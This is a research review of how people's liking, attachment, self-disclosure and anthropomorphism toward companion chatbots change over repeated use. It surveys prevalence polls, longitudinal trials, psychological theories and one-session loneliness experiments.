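# How People's Perceptions of Companion Chatbots Change With Repeated Use

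## Companion chatbots and what counts as long-term use

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Some people try a companion chatbot only once, while others talk to the same one most days for months. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether people who use one repeatedly come to like it more or less, grow attached to it, start to credit it with feelings or consciousness, or become less lonely. Their findings conflict, perhaps partly because they have followed people for very different lengths of time and asked them very different things.

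### What makes a chatbot a companion

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, defines companion AI as a conversational agent that allows repeated social and emotional interaction and that people use, or companies market, as a friend, confidant, partner, coach or supportive listener. Either use or marketing is enough to qualify. Replika fits the definition by design. Its users pick a name and an avatar, say whether they want a friend or a romantic partner, and can phone it. Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

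ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot only when people use it as one. It is a general-purpose assistant, and its developers caution against relying on it emotionally. But users can ask about a spreadsheet and write about a bad night in the same text box, so they can start using it as a companion without downloading anything or deciding to look for one. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. They found that some people confided in ChatGPT and some used Replika for help with their writing. Users of both chatbots liked the personal, emotionally apt replies, as well as things no human friend offers, such as constant availability and endless patience.

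AI assistants have also become more like companion chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as showing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. Another language model scored the models on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by about one point a year.

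By default, the language model behind a chatbot retains nothing from one conversation to the next, which would make a bond with it hard to keep up. Software around the model carries information between conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' version, a second model summarized each day's conversation, listing facts about the user, their preferences and feelings, the advice they had received, and anything the chatbot had claimed about itself. Weekly summaries combined the daily ones. The software added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions, so it could ask on Wednesday about Tuesday's job interview. Half the participants got a chatbot without the summaries. When participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, the average was 83.6 for chatbots with the summaries and 33.0 for those without.

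### How common this is

The figures depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much larger figure, 27% of American adults who use the internet, from an Elon University survey three months later.

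Most of that gap probably comes from differing definitions. The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Pew asked about fun and entertainment separately, and 25% said yes. So the 27% is better read as the share of people who use chatbots for something other than information and work than as the share who have a companion. Of that 27%, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI.

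British figures are similar. Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults to match the UK census, and 33% of them had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so regular users, for whom long-term effects matter most, were a minority even of those who had used AI in this way. Of the people who had, 68% used general-purpose assistants and 5% used purpose-built companions.

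### One user in three kinds of study

Suppose Ruth has used ChatGPT for work emails but never for companionship. She signs up with a website that pays people to take part in research.

In a one-session experiment, participants might be randomly assigned to a warm chatbot or a formal one, talk to it for half an hour and then fill in a questionnaire. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute any reliable difference between the two groups to the chatbot. The experiment measures only first impressions, but these are still useful because plenty of people have used a companion app only once. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 35% had tried a companion app and 10% had used one exactly once.

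In a repeated-use study, participants talk to the same chatbot many times and answer the same questions each time, so researchers can compare each person's later answers with their first. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to a modified version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, so the study is a randomised trial as well. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end of the study.

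They were paid £12 an hour, though, with bonuses for finished weeks, so Ruth would probably carry on even if she were bored enough to delete an app like Replika. Who takes part also matters. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already had AI companions, and 110 of them talked to an unfamiliar "Study Bot" once a week for four weeks, with 76% retention. Someone like Ruth, with no companion to compare it to, might have reacted quite differently.

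In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people every few months whether they use a chatbot for company, how often, and how lonely they feel. Participants decide for themselves whether and how much to use one. Suppose one participant, Ruth, doesn't use a chatbot in spring, moves to a new city in summer and talks to Replika every night, and has stopped by winter. The survey records these changes as they happen. But the move may have caused both her loneliness and her Replika habit, and researchers can't observe how she would have felt if she had moved and never downloaded it. Panels also lose members over time, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

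The Elon poll questioned each person once, so it is not a panel survey. Researchers can use such a poll to compare people who started using chatbots three years ago with people who started last month. But the earlier group includes only those who did not get bored and quit, so they could be fonder of their chatbots even if no one's fondness grew.

### How long is long-term?

There is no agreed threshold for long-term use. Xiang and Kikuchi (2026), in *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, point out that research on robots has no unified standard for "long-term interaction", and cite two criteria in use: at least five sessions, or at least three sessions on three consecutive days. The three-day rule comes from *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025), a review of 120 studies, which words it slightly more strictly as more than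 three sessions across three consecutive days. By either rule, Ruth would be a long-term user by the end of her first working week. A low threshold presumably made sense for robots, when each extra session meant bringing a person and a machine into the same room, but it makes less sense for an app on a phone.

Other studies go on far longer. Xiang and Kikuchi's examples include two weeks of chatbot use by first-year university students, twelve weeks with 25 Replika users, and interviews with older people who had kept a companion robot called Hyodol for 18 months on average. Some panel surveys run for a year. A study's length can change its result. In a six-month study of Hyodol, effects appeared at three months but were gone by six, so the study would have counted as a success if it had ended at three months.

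Calendar time can also mislead. The core of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, or between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes in total. Manoli and colleagues admitted only people who had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month. A month in the trial therefore involved about as much conversation as a light week for a heavy user. Four weekly chats with Study Bot also took a month. The length of a study in weeks is hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions it contained, how long they lasted and whether the person wanted them.

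### How researchers measure perceptions

Nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires, and the wording often decides what a finding means.

Liking is the simplest to measure. After each conversation, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues set two sliders from 0 to 100, one running from "dislike" to "like" and the other from "boring" to "engaging". For closeness, they chose from seven drawings of two circles, representing themselves and the AI, with increasing overlap. They used another slider to show whether they viewed the AI as more like a tool or more like a friend. This scale is easy to answer, but it combines usefulness and affection, so a person who finds the chatbot both very useful and very dear has to answer near the middle, as does a person who finds it neither.

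Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to the chatbot, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness. According to Hwang and colleagues, one of the most common instruments is the Godspeed scales, on which people rate a machine between opposites such as fake and natural, or machinelike and humanlike. Other questionnaires measure what kind of mind people attribute to the chatbot, and separate the capacity to feel (pain, joy, fear) from the capacity to act (planning, memory, self-control). Kirk and colleagues asked people how conscious AI assistants seem in conversation, and then whether they really are conscious. Answers to the first question correlated only weakly with answers to the second and to related items (about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match), so many people evidently feel that an assistant is conscious without believing that it is.

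Attachment is harder to define, because the word comes from research on bonds between people and it is still disputed whether an emotional bond with a program is the same thing. Researchers measure several things they expect to accompany it. One is separation distress, which is sadness when conversations end or when the person loses access. Kirk and colleagues measured it with a single weekly statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They also asked about reliance (wanting to bring problems to the AI between sessions, or acting on its advice) and self-disclosure (telling the chatbot personal things). Hwang and colleagues add measures like those used for addictions: whether the activity dominates a person's thinking, whether they need more of it for the same effect, and whether stopping feels bad.

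People may not report such things accurately, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so staying took extra time but earned them nothing more. Those who stayed had higher separation distress (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9), which suggests that saying goodbye partly reflects the same feeling. Some participants may have said goodbye just to be polite, since people say please and thank you even to machines they have just met. A goodbye rate therefore means little without another rate to compare it with.

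### Three questions that often merge

How a person sees the chatbot, how attached they are to it, and how well they are doing in life are separate matters. Liking, human-likeness and the tool-to-friend slider concern how a person sees the chatbot, while separation distress and the goodbye concern attachment. To measure how people are doing, researchers use standard health questionnaires that don't mention chatbots. Kirk and colleagues used scales for loneliness, contact with friends and family, depression and anxiety, and general well-being before and after the month.

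The answers can vary independently. Ruth could call her chatbot a tool, miss it badly when it is gone, and be exactly as lonely as before. Manoli and colleagues found something similar in their interviews, where people described deep attachments to chatbots but denied in the same conversation that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users considered their AI a friend, while 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters and 36% would not miss it at all. After using it, 77% often or sometimes felt better. Feeling better after a chat is a change in mood, and a person's mood can improve every evening for a month without the person being any less lonely at the end.

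Researchers don't always separate these categories in the same way. Kirk and colleagues count feeling understood by the AI as a marker of attachment, alongside separation distress, but it could equally count as a judgement about how perceptive the chatbot seems. If people feel less understood over the weeks but sadder to stop, whether their attachment grew depends on which of the two markers is used.

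## Why perceptions might change with repeated contact

Suppose Ruth goes on to have fifty conversations with the same chatbot. Several theories imply different things about how the fiftieth should compare with the first. On one theory she should have grown close to the chatbot, on another she should be bored with it, and on a third she should treat it much as she did on the first day. People developed these theories with friendships, television audiences, drug use or desktop computers in mind, so applying them to chatbots takes some interpretation.

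### Social penetration theory

In 1973, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory, which holds that two people become close by telling each other about themselves. Closeness follows as self-disclosure grows in breadth (how many areas of life come up) and depth (how private the details are). Textbooks usually compare a person to an onion, with tastes and small talk on the outside and fears and deeply held beliefs near the centre. As the relationship develops, both people weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. If the drawbacks start to outweigh the benefits, they tell each other less and drift apart.

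According to the outline in the communication textbook A First Look, disclosure deepens quickly at first and slows once people reach the guarded inner layers, and most relationships stall before they reach a stable exchange of intimate matters. Ruth might talk about work in her first week and her mother's illness in her third, and then add little that is new. A study would fit the theory if it found fast change in the first two weeks and almost none afterwards, or if most participants never got beyond small talk. The clearest evidence against the theory would be closeness that developed before disclosure or without it.

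*My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021) used the theory to interpret interviews with 18 Replika users. It proposed a sequence that begins with curiosity, moves through growing trust and disclosure, and ends in a stable state where people may talk to the chatbot less often but still value it. If so, a drop in use late in a study isn't evidence that attachment has dropped.

A related account, uncertainty reduction theory, starts from the idea that strangers need to work out how each other will behave. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) interprets the theory to mean that people seek a lot of information in their first few meetings and then much less, as reciprocity and liking become more important. So Ruth could stop asking the chatbot about itself while coming to like it more, and a researcher who tracked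 only her curiosity could mistake the change for boredom.

### Disclosure when only one side takes a risk

Altman and Taylor's theory describes two people who both disclose personal information and both have something to lose. If Ruth tells a colleague about her debts, he might think less of her or tell others. When he responds with an embarrassing story of his own, he takes a similar risk. A chatbot has nothing to lose by disclosing, so it isn't obvious that the theory applies to chatbots at all.

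People seem willing to tell a chatbot about themselves even when it discloses little in return. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analyzes the content of 60 conversations from a study in which people talked to Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot, seven times over three weeks. The users disclosed more than the chatbot did, and more intimately. The chatbot mostly asked questions, and people disclosed more when it asked more. The researchers suspected that this imbalance might hinder a relationship, but they couldn't test that by counting disclosures in transcripts.

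A doctoral thesis from the University of Oslo, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), concludes from three studies of Replika users that relationships develop mostly as Altman and Taylor would expect, if their theory is loosened to allow one-sided disclosure. The first study may understate how often this one-sidedness puts people off, because its 18 participants already had an established relationship with Replika, and anyone put off had presumably quit. Newer chatbots can also imitate self-disclosure. Kirk and colleagues varied how the chatbot behaved in their four-week trial, including whether it gradually disclosed things about itself.

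Risk may matter more than reciprocity. Disclosure between people takes time mainly because it is dangerous to tell a new acquaintance too much too soon. Without that danger, a chatbot user could mention her debts in the first conversation, as people sometimes do with a stranger on a train they'll never see again. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68.2 out of 100 on average, while the other markers of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. The higher comfort rating is consistent with this explanation, although it doesn't show how much participants actually shared.

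But low risk can't fully explain why people confide in chatbots. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* covers an experiment in which people told a chatbot more when the researchers had presented it as a person. If fear of judgement were the only thing holding people back, they should have told it less. The effect was modest, and some participants suspected a bot anyway. Perhaps confiding in something that can't care seems a little pointless. Ruth also still takes some risk, since a company may store what she types. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, distinguishes how exposed people feel to another's judgement from how private the system really is. The feeling of exposure should determine what they disclose.

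The claim that closeness follows disclosure could well hold for chatbots, but the claim that disclosure deepens slowly seems much less likely to. If people will tell a chatbot private things on the first day, a very personal first conversation is weak evidence that they feel close to it.

### Computers as social actors

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, gave reasons to expect little change. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and so have no automatic way of treating a machine's social signals differently. People praised by a computer react much as if a person had praised them, even though they know otherwise. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called such reactions mindless, meaning that people apply social rules without considering whether the rules fit. Researchers call this account "computers are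 social actors" (CASA).

In a well-known 1994 experiment, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in the next room. Scores averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were being polite to the computer. The comparison included only 20 people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms.

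Heyselaar's result counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that experience makes no difference. Heyselaar suspects that the students of the 1990s were polite because a computer with any social behaviour was new to them. But people in 2022 may instead have assumed that the two computers shared data, and been polite in both rooms. Both experiments also used a deliberately impersonal machine that never called itself "I", whereas companion chatbots have names and ask how the user slept. And Heyselaar compared two generations of students rather than following the same people through repeated conversations.

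If Reeves and Nass were right, Ruth should be as polite to her chatbot in the fiftieth conversation as in the first. Their account doesn't imply that she will disclose the same amount each time, though. People tend to open up to new acquaintances gradually, so if Ruth mindlessly treats the chatbot as one, she may tell it more each week for that reason alone.

In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) accept the original account's claim that people respond to machines mindlessly, but not that these responses stay the same. They suggest that people who deal with machines often enough learn separate habits, or "scripts", for doing so, and then apply those without thinking. They cite children whose social responses to robots declined over time, and users of a smartphone agent who didn't trust it at first but came to over two months. This is more plausible than the original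 account but harder to test, because a learned script could be warmer or colder than the one it replaces.

### Habituation, liking and wanting

Heyselaar's explanation is an example of habituation, in which a response weakens as people encounter the same thing repeatedly. For instance, children in some studies learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. Ruth should likewise find her chatbot most appealing early on, and its appeal should fall fastest over the first several conversations and then level off. Her enjoyment should fall more than her sense that the chatbot is useful, because correct answers remain useful even after its jokes become repetitive.

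Ratings can fall without habituation, though. Ruth may have lowered her opinion of the chatbot because she found that it gives bad advice. A break would help distinguish these explanations, because a habituated response usually recovers somewhat after time away, while there is no particular reason to expect a low opinion of its advice to improve.

A chatbot with memory also changes as people use it. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that a user at interaction 500 is responding to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, and that the user's own behaviour helped change it. New material could slow habituation, but the chatbot may use the same stock phrases on every new topic.

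Boredom normally makes people stop, but the difference between liking and wanting helps explain why it sometimes doesn't. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews a theory of drug addiction in which certain dopamine systems in the brain produce the drive to take a drug, but not the pleasure of taking it. According to the theory, repeated use makes these systems more sensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without liking it more.

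Kirk and colleagues designed their trial partly to test whether something similar happens with chatbots. If it does, Ruth would rate her conversations lower each week but be keener to have the next one. The analogy needs separate evidence, since drugs act on the brain chemically and chatbots don't. People also keep doing things they no longer much enjoy for more ordinary reasons, such as routine or having no one else awake to talk to. If only some users are vulnerable, an average across the whole sample could hide the effect on them.

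### Attachment and one-sided bonds

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why frightened infants run to a particular adult and protest when that adult leaves. In the version Hwang and colleagues summarise, people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. A chatbot could fit that description because it is available at any hour and never seems annoyed. Fabes and colleagues cite work by Xie and Pentina, who found that distressed and isolated people could become attached to Replika when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security.

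On this theory, what happened in the conversations should matter more than how many there were. Five bad nights on which the chatbot calmed Ruth down should strengthen her attachment more than fifty cheerful chats about television. She needn't come to like it more, because people can depend on someone they don't find especially entertaining. Her attachment also might not show until she was upset or lost access, so a study of contented people with uninterrupted access could easily miss it.

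Parasocial relationships are one-sided bonds, such as those audiences form with broadcasters and fictional characters. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in the 1950s. A viewer can feel that she knows a newsreader after years of watching him, though she has never told him anything and he doesn't know who she is. If bonds with chatbots work the same way, they should grow with familiarity even when the conversations stay impersonal, and knowing that the chatbot is a program shouldn't prevent them.

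Unlike a newsreader, a chatbot talks back, as Hwang and colleagues note. That makes it more like an acquaintance, but researchers haven't agreed on what to call the connection people form with it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* lists "synthetic relationality" and "artificial intimacy" among the proposed terms, and notes that some researchers avoid deciding whether it is a relationship at all.

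### When people anthropomorphise

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise a thing more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply to it. They proposed that people also do this more when they need to understand and predict the thing's behaviour, and when they lack connection with other people.

Repeated contact could alter each of these. As Ruth learns how chatbots work, she can explain their behavior without relying on human psychology. She also gets better at predicting her chatbot's replies, so she has less need to imagine what it is thinking. Both changes should reduce anthropomorphism. If she stays lonely, she still has a motive to see the chatbot as a companion, but that motive should weaken if the chatbot relieves her loneliness. A chatbot that remembers her and talks about its own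 "feelings" also keeps giving her reasons to think of it as human, so a decline in anthropomorphism doesn't necessarily follow from the theory.

Perceptions of how humanlike a chatbot is may have more room to fall than to rise, because they can start high. Li and colleagues cite a test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of conversations, and note that such impressions can form within about five minutes. Those judges didn't know which partner was the machine, whereas companion users generally know they are talking to one.

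*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tests the hypothesis that people who most want to connect anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and that those who do so notice larger effects on their dealings with other people. If this is right, anthropomorphism is a change in perception that also leads to other changes.

### What each theory predicts

The predictions below are inferences, and a dash means that a theory implies nothing definite.

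| Theory | Liking | Self-disclosure | Attachment | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social penetration | Rises while rewards exceed costs | Broadens and deepens, fastest early on | Grows after disclosure | – |
| Computers are social actors | Social reactions at once, then steady | At the pace usual between people | – | Social behaviour from the start, without belief |
| Learned scripts for machines | Changes in either direction | Changes in either direction | – | Human habits give way to habits for chatbots |
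| Habituation | Falls, then levels off | – | – | – |
| Liking and wanting | Flat or falling | – | Drive to return grows | – |
| Attachment theory | Need not change | More when distressed | Grows with comfort received; shows at separation | – |
| Parasocial relationships | Grows with familiarity | Not required | Grows with familiarity | Feels like someone known, despite knowing it is a program |
| Epley and colleagues | – | – | – | Falls as the chatbot becomes predictable, less so in lonely people |

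Ratings from a single session can't distinguish social penetration from habituation. A user might rate her first conversation 70 out of 100 under either theory, and only later ratings would show whether she was warming to the chatbot or tiring of it. Even then, the average across users could mislead, because it might stay flat while some people grew fonder of the chatbot and others got bored.

To distinguish simple habituation from a split between liking and wanting, researchers need to measure both repeatedly. After every session, Sumida and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people whether the agent was fun to talk to and whether they wanted to talk to it again, then averaged the two answers into one enjoyment score. If liking fell while wanting rose, that score might not change.

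Habituation and learned scripts could both make people less interested in a chatbot over several weeks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could then switch people to an unfamiliar chatbot. Interest should recover if people had tired of the old one, but stay low if they were following habits learned for chatbots in general.

Controlling what people talk about helps researchers compare social penetration with parasocial bonds. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to emotional and personal topics and others to debates about UK policy. If closeness depends on disclosure, it should grow mainly in the first group, whereas a parasocial bond could grow in both. Social penetration also requires disclosure to come before closeness, and one questionnaire at the end of one chat can't show which came first.

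A single session is enough to distinguish some pairs of explanations. An experimenter can check whether people are polite to a chatbot and then ask whether they think it has feelings. If they are polite but don't think it has feelings, that would support Reeves and Nass's explanation over one based on conscious anthropomorphism. Explanations based on attachment theory and parasocial relationships could still be hard to tell apart after months of data, because both predict a growing bond. To distinguish them, researchers would need to record when people were distressed and whether they turned to the chatbot for comfort.

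## What one-session experiments find and what they leave out

After fifteen minutes with a chatbot, people tend to report feeling closer to it. Single-conversation experiments have established this fairly well and give some idea of what causes it.

### Reading a stranger's disclosures

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. The studies used a text version of the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. After introductions, each student answered eight questions and read the partner's answer to each. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got "deep talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. All students rated their closeness to the partner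 before and after the questions, using a nine-picture version of the overlapping-circles scale.

The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand from six human students and from PaLM 2, a Google language model that played six fictional students. The website added random delays to make it look as if someone was typing.

In the first study, all 322 students believed their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the AI's answers rated their closeness to the partner at 4.48 on average, against 3.85 for those who had read human answers. After small talk the human answers scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that difference could easily be chance. The AI's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who used more of them. This plausibly explains the AI's higher score after deep talk, but the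 evidence comes from only twelve sets of answers. Unlike the fictional student whose answers the AI wrote, the human students also had a reason to hold back, because they were writing for a stranger in the same room.

The second study used only deep talk, and the researchers told some students that their partner was an AI. Those students felt less close to their partner (3.72, against 4.17 for students who thought the partner was human) and wrote slightly shorter answers, but their closeness still rose by about a point between the introductions and the end.

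The data suggest that students felt less close to any partner labelled as an AI, including the real humans. The AI's advantage over humans also looked smaller under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed that advantage was not significant (p = 0.16). The claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human" is therefore a little stronger than the data support.

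### Being listened to

The partners' answers in that experiment were written in advance, so no partner responded to anything a student had said. *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) used a live chatbot and varied how it responded. In the first study, 163 people in Italy talked to it for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers either instructed it to be warm and empathetic, instructed it to be factual and unemotional, or left it on its default settings. People felt closer to the warm version and found it more human-like. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that the default version did about as well as the factual one.

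A second study, with 158 people, tested whether the topic matters as much as the response. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones from the Fast Friends procedure, and answered either warmly or factually. The style of its answers had a larger effect than the type of question. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly: people disclosed more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

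Random assignment supports only the first step in that chain. The researchers chose which questions people got, but they didn't control how responsive people found the chatbot. People who already felt close to it may have judged it more responsive for that reason.

Other experiments also suggest that style matters. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated a chatbot with a "relational" style higher than one with a "transparent" style on closeness (3.62 against 2.83), trust and human-likeness, but found the two about equally helpful. In Folk, Yu and Dunn's *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, 801 people shared good news with a partner who was either supportive or less so. The partner's style affected how people felt afterwards, but believing the partner was a human rather than a chatbot made no difference.

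That last result conflicts with the label effect that Kleinert and colleagues found. Perhaps the label matters less once the partner responds to what a person has said, because its replies give people a better basis for judging it.

### Loneliness before and after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured loneliness instead of closeness in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to one of five fifteen-minute activities. The chatbot, "Jessie", ran on a version of GPT-3. Participants answered a three-item loneliness questionnaire on 100-point scales before and after the activity.

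| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to the chatbot, believing it human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about as much as another person did, and loneliness rose among people who did nothing. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that chatbots relieve loneliness as well as human company does and better than YouTube. But the human company was a stranger on the same website, not a friend. The evidence that chatbots work better than YouTube is also weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the researchers tested each group against its own starting point, and the drop after YouTube only just missed significance. With 37 people in one group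 and 54 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real but modest benefit from YouTube.

A larger experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. It assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4: a caring companion, an assistant that avoided emotional language, or a limited program that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change with the limited program. Average ratings of how heard people felt were 70.6 with the companion, 24.9 with the assistant and 11.5 with the limited program. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than how competent the chatbot seemed.

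People might have reported less loneliness because the first questionnaire had told them what the study was about. So the researchers ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked about loneliness only at the end. Loneliness scores were 25.6 for those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited program. This answers the objection fairly well, although some of the gap could reflect boredom from spending fifteen minutes with a program that could only discuss grammar and arithmetic.

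Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) summarises further results that De Freitas later presented at a business school. The chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, so the benefit can't come only from putting one's feelings into words. Lonelier people benefited more.

### The same chatbot for a week

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day for seven days. This version ran on GPT-4 and remembered details from earlier conversations. A control group just answered the loneliness questions, once a day. The researchers assigned people to the groups, so nobody had chosen to use a companion chatbot, and they paid a $15 bonus for finishing the week. Even so, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, probably because taking part took about twenty minutes a day with the chatbot and under two without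 it. The main analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group who completed every day. Including those who dropped out gave similar results.

Loneliness was lower after the conversation than before it on each of the seven days. Over the week, it averaged 36.6 before and 30.7 after. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller and roughly constant on the other six. A one-session experiment with this chatbot would therefore have correctly found that a conversation reduces loneliness, but would have overestimated the typical reduction.

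Loneliness also fell from day to day, but at about the same rate in the control group, whose members never talked to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that daily questions about loneliness may themselves have seemed caring. They compared the control group's ratings with the chatbot group's ratings from just after each conversation, and the chatbot group's were significantly lower on four of the seven days. These results are evidence of brief daily relief, but they don't show that people were any less lonely the next morning than they would have been without the chatbot.

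The paper's wording changed accordingly. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", and the passage that Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes limits the claim to periods of a day and a week. Trials that last several weeks can better detect lasting changes. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, in which daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow student helped more than texting with a chatbot. The fifteen-minute comparison would not suggest this result.

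Another 246 people in the week-long study never used the chatbot and only predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each conversation. They expected an average drop of 4.4 points, not far from the 5.9 the chatbot group reported. If people can guess the result that closely, some participants may have reported feeling less lonely because they thought they were supposed to.

### Why researchers still use one session

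Random assignment isolates a cause best when little else happens after it. In Kleinert and colleagues' second study, students read the same answers under two different labels, so the answers themselves can't explain why students felt less close to a partner labelled "AI". That comparison would be very hard to run for a month, because participants would have to stay deceived the whole time. Deception can fail within fifteen minutes, as it did for 63% of the people who talked to a chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues had disguised as a human.

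Short experiments keep nearly everyone who starts. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports several short studies and one that lasted 28 days. The 28-day study enrolled 2,539 people, but the researchers could analyse only 981. When so many people leave, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable.

One-session experiments can still lose participants through exclusions. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people for their five-way comparison and excluded 305, mostly for wrongly answering a confusing question about what the study had asked them. The results were similar with those people included. If a participant waited more than a minute for a human partner, the researchers switched them to the disguised chatbot, so assignment to those two groups wasn't entirely random.

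### What one session cannot measure

**Habituation.** Novelty can make a first conversation more appealing, so first-session ratings of enjoyment and relief are likely to be higher than later ones. The week with Jessie fits this pattern, as does older work that De Freitas and colleagues cite, in which people found a simpler chatbot less enjoyable and more predictable over time.

Early judgements of a chatbot's ability could be too high or too low, because they start from people's expectations. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review of robot studies, argues that first impressions depend heavily on how a robot looks, and that people correct them as they see what it can do. An impressive appearance should make early ratings too high, but someone who expects little could think more of the robot after using it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people thought more highly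 of an AI's emotional support after talking to it for five minutes than before.

In a one-session experiment, the chatbot has no earlier conversations to recall, and the user can't yet feel that they share a past with it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* treats this sense of a shared past as one of three things that make talking to a chatbot feel reciprocal, along with the chatbot's responsiveness and its apparent point of view. If that is correct, first-session ratings should underestimate how close users feel after repeated use.

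In *Tailored to you* (2026), people's closeness to the chatbot rose slightly from session to session (an effect of 0.19 standard deviations). It rose no faster when the chatbot had a memory than when it didn't, so the increase may have come from something about repeated contact other than the stored facts. People can also rate a chatbot with a poor memory too highly after a single session, because it hasn't yet had a chance to forget anything.

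If people reveal more about themselves over several weeks, and feel closer as a result, a one-session experiment will underestimate both. Experimenters try to avoid this by using the Fast Friends questions, which compress a gradual exchange of personal information into 15 minutes. But this method may produce more closeness than a new user would feel, because few people would be asked for their most treasured memory in an ordinary first conversation with a chatbot. We also learn little from it about when people would volunteer such things, because the experimenter chooses when to ask.

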